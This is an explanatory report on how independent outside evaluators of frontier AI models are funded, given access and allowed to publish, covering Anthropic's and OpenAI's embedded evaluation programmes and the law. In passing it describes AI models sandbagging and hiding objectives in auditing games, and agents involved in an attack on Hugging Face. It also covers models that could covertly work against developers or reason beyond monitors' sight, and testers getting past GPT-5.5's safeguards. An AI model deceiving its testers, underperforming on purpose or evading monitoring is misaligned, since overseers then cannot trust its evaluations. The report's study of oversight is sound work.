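On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly, although it thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that neither source exists yet.

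Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the coming year.

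The evaluation fees probably matter little to Accenture. Even Anthropic's entire $1 billion, or $200 million a year, would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. That makes Accenture much less financially dependent on a client than a small nonprofit with one large client. But a bad report could harm a partnership that Accenture expects to grow quickly, and evaluators at Faculty know who their parent company's partners are.

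Under the minimum conditions in the open letter published the same day, embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should have no other significant commercial business with them, and should accept no reward that depends on their findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. NPR reported that neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release addressed the conflict.

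Anthropic can reasonably answer that it does not rely entirely on one evaluator. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the agreement is non-exclusive and that Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators. If Accenture and a donor-funded group examined the same question separately, readers could compare their answers.

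### OpenAI's assessors and the Goodfire report

OpenAI offers payment to all its third-party assessors, directly or as free use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that no payment ever depends on the results. This is an important safeguard, but it covers only the current assessment, and OpenAI can still decide whom to invite to the next one.

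In November 2026 OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments. In many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some vetting makes sense when people will handle trade secrets and unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use this power to reject a known critic, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person was rejected for security reasons or for their criticism.

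Goodfire is an investor-backed company that studies the internal workings of models. A funding round in February 2026 valued it at $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). On the day of OpenAI's announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The fullest summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (in Chinese), reports that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI was investigating its models' security incidents, and that Sam Altman took part in the discussions. The companies reached no deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

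The story rests on unnamed sources at one outlet, and the articles that repeat it don't independently confirm it. If it is right, the possible sale was worth much more to Goodfire's owners than any likely evaluation fee. For example, if they thought they still had a 10% chance of selling for $5 billion, and otherwise expected the company to keep its February value, that chance would be worth $375 million to them. A harsh report about OpenAI could put the sale at risk. Their refusal is some evidence that they weren't desperate to please OpenAI, though they refused because they planned to sell to developers in general.

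Goodfire also has a small tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested $1 million in it in 2025. The two ties could bias Goodfire's judgement in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

Goodfire's conflict may do limited harm because its assignment has little to do with judging OpenAI. ITPro reported that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to fix problems during training. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The work could well make the models safer, but the Frontier Model Forum would call it supplementation, so it shouldn't count as a check on OpenAI's claims.

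OpenAI was also in talks in October 2026 to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, which again cited The Information. Trail of Bits is not one of the four assessors, but each such purchase would turn a possible outside reviewer into an internal team, and the field has few outside reviewers.

### Shares, former employers and future jobs

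An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest even when the organisation has none. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model used to work for a developer, and developers pay partly in shares that employees can't always sell when they leave.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI and had shares in it. She wrote that she would have sold them sooner, but she could sell only intermittently, and OpenAI didn't let her donate them or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. The pledge greatly reduced her personal stake, though someone who cares about a charity may still want its donation to be large. Developers could solve much of this problem by letting employees who leave to become evaluators sell their shares at once.

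Friendships are harder to give up than payment. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties can help an evaluator learn what is happening inside a company, but they also make it unpleasant to write that a friend's team did careless work.

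Evaluators may be influenced more by jobs they hope to get at developers than by jobs they once held there. A young researcher at a nonprofit can expect a large rise in pay by moving to a developer, and might hesitate to embarrass a likely employer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare this to regulators taking jobs at firms they once oversaw. But the hope of a job doesn't always encourage leniency, because an evaluator with good evidence could also impress a developer by finding a serious flaw.

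### Which remedy removes which pressure?

| Remedy | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Losing fees after a critical report | Losing access; pleasing donors |
| Pooled industry fund | Losing one developer's fees | Pleasing the industry as a whole |
| Random assignment | Leniency to win the next job | Other business, shares and friendships |
| Public money | Dependence on developers' money | Pleasing the government |
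| Limits on other business | Protecting a larger commercial relationship | Losing evaluation work or access |
| Cooling-off periods | Some of the influence of past and future jobs | Friendships and shared assumptions |
| Disclosure | None directly | All of them, though readers can allow for them |

Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed version of a pooled fund. AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period with one company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

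Developers should be able to afford the contributions. Anthropic's planned spending on capacity with Accenture averages $200 million a year, at least four times the largest contribution in that range. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, but its members are the companies being evaluated, and although they compete with each other, they share an interest in evaluations that don't delay launches. A fixed formula for contributions would help, as long as companies couldn't leave the fund after a bad report.

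Random assignment deals most directly with evaluators' fear of losing the next job. It requires at least two qualified evaluators, but it can work with few. If three groups are qualified to test a model's biology skills, and the fund picks one by lot each time, each group has a one-third chance of the next job whatever it reported last time. This protection depends on the developer being unable to strike names off the list, since evaluators would otherwise have a reason to avoid offending it.

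Developers have a serious objection to sharing evaluators, which is that someone who works inside one company could carry its secrets to another. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October 2026 was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator that sells its services would then depend on a single client while it works there. If developers want such a rule, there is a stronger case for a fund that guarantees the evaluator's income between clients.

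Public money avoids dependence on the industry, and METR already gets some. But a government that hopes to attract AI investment may not welcome a report that delays a major launch, and a new government may cancel the evaluator's funding. Several independent sources of money would protect an evaluator better than one generous source.

Financial auditing offers a precedent for limiting an evaluator's other business. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling services built on Claude. Accenture might well choose the sales, and the field would then lose an evaluator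 with money and staff.

Conflicts of interest are easy to disclose, and the AEF-1 standard already covers them, but disclosure may protect readers less than it seems to. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Professional evaluators with reputations at stake may behave better, but removing a conflict protects readers much more than disclosing it.

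### Donors have expectations too

Donors to AI safety groups often believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator they fund may feel that a frightening result will help it get its next grant. METR mentions the danger of humanity losing control of AI in its mission, which is a reasonable subject to study but hardly a neutral starting point. Its funding also grew rapidly in a year of alarming incidents.

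METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all five of its reviews, so its published record is hard to explain as simple alarmism. Donors who wanted alarm might have preferred it to disagree.

Other critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. Their concern has some basis, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Still, an evaluator trying to protect an investor's stake would hardly have published METR's November findings just before Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

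The two criticisms predict opposite errors, and METR's critical findings alone don't show which, if either, is right. A better test would be to have groups with different funders evaluate the same model and see whether their verdicts differ consistently. Donors could fund this, including evaluations by competent people who think the risks are overstated.

### Too few people without ties

Strict rules could leave hardly anyone to do evaluations. Freedman told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A two-year ban on evaluating a former employer would exclude many of the people who best understand its systems, and their knowledge would go out of date while they waited. A ban on later working for a developer might discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators.

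In practice, evaluators need access more than any one developer needs a particular evaluator, even though a shortage of evaluators makes it easier for each one to refuse bad terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Evaluators can use people with ties to a developer without letting them decide the verdict. Someone who left OpenAI last year could explain its training system and help design a test, while colleagues with no shares or friends there grade the results and write the conclusions. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR already tries to balance the skills a project needs against potential bias. A fund could also pay a second team to repeat a small random sample of the first team's work, which is the part of the Gujarat package that needs the fewest experts without conflicts of interest.

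## What access and publication rights do outside evaluators have?

Outside evaluators of an unreleased AI model have whatever access and publication rights its developer agrees to give them. Those rights grew in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's and gave up its veto over what they publish. OpenAI admitted four organisations for narrower assessments and keeps more control than Anthropic over whom they talk to and what they can reveal. Both companies did this voluntarily and could decline to renew it, which gives evaluators a reason not to offend them, especially those with the most access.

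### What more access can rule out

With deeper access, an evaluator can rule out more of the ways a reassuring result could be wrong. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for describing access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. They also define three access levels (AL1 to AL3) that combine model access with information.

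At AL1, the evaluator has very little information and only black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading answers. A dangerous answer is good evidence of danger. A clean result mostly rules out dangers that an ordinary user could bring out with moderate effort. It is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do, because the evaluator can't always tell a refusal from inability, or a weak model from one underperforming on purpose. In Anthropic's auditing game, the one team that could only exchange messages with the model never found its hidden objective.

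AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information. Grey-box access is more than being able to prompt a model but less than having its weights. For a dangerous-capability test, the most valuable parts are probably a version of the model that doesn't refuse and the ability to train it further. An evaluator with both can start to rule out that a determined attacker would get much more from the model than the evaluator did.

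At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access, including to the model's weights and internal activity, and comprehensive information. This access lets the evaluator look for hidden objectives as well as hidden abilities, though the search may still fail. In the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, testers who could measure the models' internal activity and retrain them classified only two of the five models correctly.

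How much an evaluator can learn from any of the three kinds of access depends on how long they have it. An evaluator who has the weights for four days may learn less than one who has prompted the model for a month.

These levels describe access to a model, but many safety claims are about the company. To check whether a developer monitors its internal agents, an evaluator needs incident records and staff who are willing to talk. Embedded evaluation is meant to provide both. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to track decisions about how it builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

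Anyone can buy something close to AL1 access to a released model. Evaluators need the developer's permission for anything beyond that, unless the model is open-weight. Each increase in access makes the test stronger, but it also makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

### A strong test that nobody hears about

Publication rights determine how much of that strength reaches the public. Let $m$ be the chance that an evaluator misses a danger, and $v$ the chance that the developer keeps the public from learning of a danger the evaluator has found. The chance that the public never hears of a real danger is then

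$$M = m + (1-m)v$$

Suppose one evaluator has shallow access and misses 60% of dangerous models, but can publish freely. Another has deep access and misses only 10%, but the developer blocks half of its alarming findings. The public would not learn about 60% of dangerous models in the first case and 55% in the second, so the deeper access would achieve almost nothing for the public. If 20% of all models are dangerous and there are no false alarms, a model with no published finding against it has a 13% chance of being dangerous in the first case and 12% in the second. With deep access and free publication, that chance would fall to about 2%.

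These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $v$. In the second case, the developer also learns of the danger 90% of the time and may fix it, so a confidential test can make a model much safer while giving outsiders little reason to believe it is safer.

If an evaluator has the right to disclose that the developer removed something important to the conclusions, readers can at least tell which reports were censored, even though they can't see what was removed.

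### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face published a lot about the terms they worked under. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee contracting with METR worked at OpenAI's offices. They had seven specific questions to answer about the period from June 26 to July 13, which OpenAI chose. METR says that earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned fixes were all out of scope. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not assess whether OpenAI had investigated properly or planned the right fixes.

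OpenAI first planned to have the investigators on site from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first private report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete. They returned on August 15 and 16 and received a fuller set of transcripts, eleven days before they published.

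The third visit corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended after two days, readers might have misunderstood how the agents cooperated.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report.

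OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such changes can improve a report, but emphasis and tone strongly affect how alarming readers find it, and outsiders can't compare the drafts.

The investigators admitted that fear of deterring future invitations had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. This fear wasn't simply self-interest, because the public may learn more in the long run if a gentler report lets outsiders examine the next incident. But readers can't tell how much gentler the report was, and an evaluator could use the same argument at every later incident for as long as access remains voluntary.

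OpenAI also deserves some credit for doing more than it needed to do just to look open. It let outside investigators in while its own investigation was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

### What the companies promised and the evaluators asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more than this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later, as Reuters reported. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Late that month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which listed independent evaluation as one of four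 safety measures but didn't specify how it should work.

By mid-October more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the open letter on minimum conditions. They asked for broad access to the companies, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, requires less because it covers ordinary third-party evaluations as well as embedded ones. Neither the letter nor the standard binds a developer that hasn't agreed to it.

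On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that evaluators be open about redactions and what they couldn't see, Reuters reported. METR also wanted evaluators who run their own experiments to have roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have. That would include training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones.

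Disclosing access limits matters more than it may seem, because a developer can fully respect an evaluator's editorial freedom and still shape the findings by withholding one set of records. If the evaluator reports that it asked for those records and didn't get them, readers can take the gap into account.

In contract negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic offered less generous terms than they had pledged. Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, and that Anthropic had become more flexible by October 8. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract, of a type already in use, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

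### The embedded programmes compared

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 and OpenAI on November 16.

| Arrangement | Scope and length | Contact with staff | Approval, redaction and public objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations, currently the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited than METR's | Anthropic must approve publication |
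| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | More limited than METR's | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (six METR staff) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from excluded subjects | No veto. Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories, and METR can object publicly |
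| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment is under discussion | Discussions where the assessment needs them | METR publishes after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
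| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Pre-approved researchers | As for METR, and no public results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes lessons as the work proceeds |

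Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ most in how they handle questions nobody planned for. METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. All other topics are open by default. OpenAI's assessors start from an agreed scope and receive what it requires. If an assessor finds a worrying lead outside that scope, it has to negotiate again.

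OpenAI's arrangement with METR gives the evaluator a fair amount of freedom within the agreed scope. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches and experiments on the training run. It can sample versions of the model saved during training and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something smaller.

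Apollo's assessment is unusual in stating in advance which claims it will test. It will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will also list any questions it couldn't assess. Stating the claims in advance has some of the benefits of preregistration, since readers can later check whether Apollo dropped any.

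Critics have complained most about the restrictions on talking to employees. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

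Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could perhaps verify this from the system's own logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. The rule has a decent reason behind it, since one employee's recollection may be wrong. But combined with the duty to report unplanned contacts, it gives an employee with a serious concern little chance of raising it privately and having it published.

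UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it looked bad. Outsiders would struggle to verify that promise, since a document can be both a trade secret and embarrassing, but Apollo may notice a pattern in what OpenAI withholds.

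Mowshowitz judged that these terms give evaluators far less access than employees have. He also noted that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest to doing so, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results influence release decisions. He still welcomed the programme as a first step with credible partners. WXPR quotes OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

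Time seems a smaller problem than scope. Transluce's first six weeks contain about 30 working days, more than AEF-1's usual minimum of 20, and Apollo has roughly four times that.

Anthropic's better terms are largely untested in public. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report after the October announcement, but neither fell under the new rules. Jurkovic and colleagues began the October review before the announcement, when Anthropic still had a veto. For the November review, METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information rather than only narrow categories. METR states the redaction terms at the top of each review. Without those statements, readers would naturally assume that both reviews came from the new programme.

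Most evaluators also have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. A probation period makes practical sense because a new evaluator may misunderstand a system or reveal something by accident. It also lets Anthropic see how an evaluator behaves under a veto before deciding whether to remove the veto.

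METR has also tried a design that doesn't depend on being embedded in one company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote a public one after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches. That would help with dangers that arise during internal use, which a test tied to a release would find too late.

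### The case for keeping secrets

Developers want to protect several kinds of information, and some of their reasons are better than others.

Customer data is the easiest exclusion to justify, because most questions about a model's abilities don't require reading a named customer's conversations, and customers haven't agreed to let METR read them. The exclusion could still matter in an investigation of misuse, where the conversations may be the main evidence.

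An evaluator can usually report a conclusion without publishing dangerous details. For example, it can write that a model gave a correct and complete answer about an important step in making a pathogen, and leave out the answer. Readers then can't check the grading, but a second evaluator with the same access could restore some of their confidence.

The dispute is mainly over trade secrets. Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and secrets could also be stolen from the evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents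 as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

An evaluator that holds secrets from several leading developers would be an attractive target, and it may have much less money for security than any of them. METR says it limits how much any one person knows by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a code name. This should limit the damage from a careless conversation or one dishonest employee, but it also makes it harder for METR's staff to check each other's work.

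Critics answer that trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information, a point that a person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings made to Reuters. METR's November assessment is an example. Data on computing power and training efficiency are highly relevant to how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, but competitors would also want them.

Model architecture raises a similar problem. Developers guard it closely, and most tests don't need it. But some monitoring systems rely on the reasoning a model writes out, and they would become less useful if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator barred from learning about the design might not discover this until the monitors had missed something.

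Some proposed protections would also weaken the evaluation. The companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams at work, according to Reuters. An observer might prevent a leak, but few employees would criticise their managers to an evaluator in front of a colleague, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews. Logging which files evaluators open and checking reports for secrets before publication would provide some of the same protection and interfere less with the evaluation.

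Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which resident examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison supports deep access, but bank examiners can keep most of what they learn confidential because they work for a public authority that can order the bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and publication is most of its leverage, so a redaction harms the public more than the same secrecy would in banking.

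### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees need to know that they can safely talk to evaluators. On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to its safety oversight bodies. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without examples, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

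Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, wrote that remaining staff would now fear losing their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

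OpenAI gave a different reason for the firings. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. They declined to give details, saying OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

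Both sides agree that the dispute involved how the researchers handled information, and Korbak and Balesni both connected it to outside safety groups. They disagree about whether the researchers shared something they clearly shouldn't have, and whether OpenAI would have reacted the same way to less troublesome employees. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom and under which rule, but neither side has published that.

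Whoever is right, an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and doesn't know which conversations, will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic has done part of this by stating which subjects are off limits and allowing the rest.

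Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That fear was at least partly mistaken, because OpenAI replied the day after the letter that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it named METR as one of them. All three researchers still thought the November terms were weaker than Altman had promised. In a post quoted by WXPR, Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

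### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test a released model without asking its developer. They choose the question and publish what they like, and no contract gives the company a right to redact. But they are usually limited to black-box access, and they have to accept terms of service that may forbid the behaviour a safety test requires. For example, someone testing whether a model will help with fraud has to ask it for that help, and an automated filter can mistake the request for a real attempt.

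According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter in 2024 arguing that companies applied their rules against misuse too broadly. They said this made people doing honest research fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. OpenAI had called The New York Times' attempts to find copyright problems in ChatGPT "hacking". Meta had threatened to withdraw the licence for its latest language model from anyone who used it to infringe intellectual property.

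The signatories asked for a safe harbour, a promise that protects people who test responsibly. It has to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. A promise not to sue would be of little use to a researcher who loses their account halfway through a study, and restoring the account wouldn't reassure a university lawyer worried about a claim for damages. The signatories also wanted a direct way to report problems. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that researchers could get a company's attention only by embarrassing it in public.

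Companies reasonably worry about such promises, because a criminal whose account has been closed can also claim to be a researcher. Checking credentials first would keep out most impostors, but it would let the company choose its evaluators again and exclude skilled people without the backing of a university or employer. A better rule would probably protect testers based on their conduct. A tester might qualify by recording the work, reporting serious flaws privately before publishing, leaving other people's data alone and never using a harmful answer. The company could still automatically suspend an account after a burst of attacks, as long as someone reviews any appeal within days.

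Letting outside evaluators probe released models seems to add fairly little risk for the developer. Attackers already probe them regardless of the terms of service, so a ban mainly deters the people most likely to report what they find.

Uninvited testers also need to know what they are testing. Nathan Lambert recounts in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic weakened its models' help for AI researchers without telling them, then backed down. Lambert was still sad to see the latest models restricted, but thought the resulting position was easy enough to understand and work with. Testers can record an open refusal accurately, but they will mistake a deliberately weakened answer for a lack of ability, and may publish a reassuring result about a model that is more capable than it appeared.

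A safe harbour should therefore include a promise not to secretly give testers a different model. For example, the developer could publish which subjects it restricts, mark restricted answers, and confirm on request which version of the model answered a given prompt. Testers could then compare results without learning how the filters work.

These measures would add checks by people the developer didn't select and can't decline to invite back, but they wouldn't let those people examine an unreleased model or find out what a company's agents do on its internal systems. As long as the protection is only a company policy, the company could narrow it after an embarrassing result.

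## Can law and government make evaluation independent of developers' consent?

Law can make evaluation independent of developers' consent, but as of December 2026 it mostly doesn't. The European Commission can test a powerful AI model over its developer's objections and demand its withdrawal from the European market. In the United States and Britain, government testers see unreleased models only because developers let them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationwide. The history of weapons testing, aircraft certification and banking suggests that legal powers help but can fail when evaluators depend on the company for information or answer to someone who doesn't want a bad result.

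### Does voluntary evaluation mainly serve developers?

Some campaigners for AI safety think voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation prevents harm only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and developers have rarely had to. Evaluators also give developers free or cheap testing, and naming them in a system card makes it look as if somebody outside the company is in control. Voluntary evaluation may also shift the burden of proof. A developer can carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, whereas these campaigners think the developer should first have to show that the model is safe.

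The White House accord of September 2026 gives this argument some support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. But this auditing is voluntary and, at least for now, has taken the place of a binding rule. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company could hire an auditor, keep a damning report private and truthfully say it had honoured the accord. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

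Defenders of voluntary evaluation reply that lawmakers can't usefully require a test that nobody knows how to run. Someone has to develop the methods, train the staff and find out what access an evaluator needs, and so far voluntary evaluators have done much of that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers, has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Some of these organisations have a commercial interest, since they would gain business if governments required audits. Still, the paper is evidence that experience from voluntary work is reaching people who write rules.

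The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 supports both sides. The institute's experts got past the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards before release. The voluntary test probably made the model safer, because OpenAI might otherwise not have known about the weakness. But OpenAI had no obligation to wait for the institute to verify the fix, so the decision to release was entirely its own.

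### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses such a risk. These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

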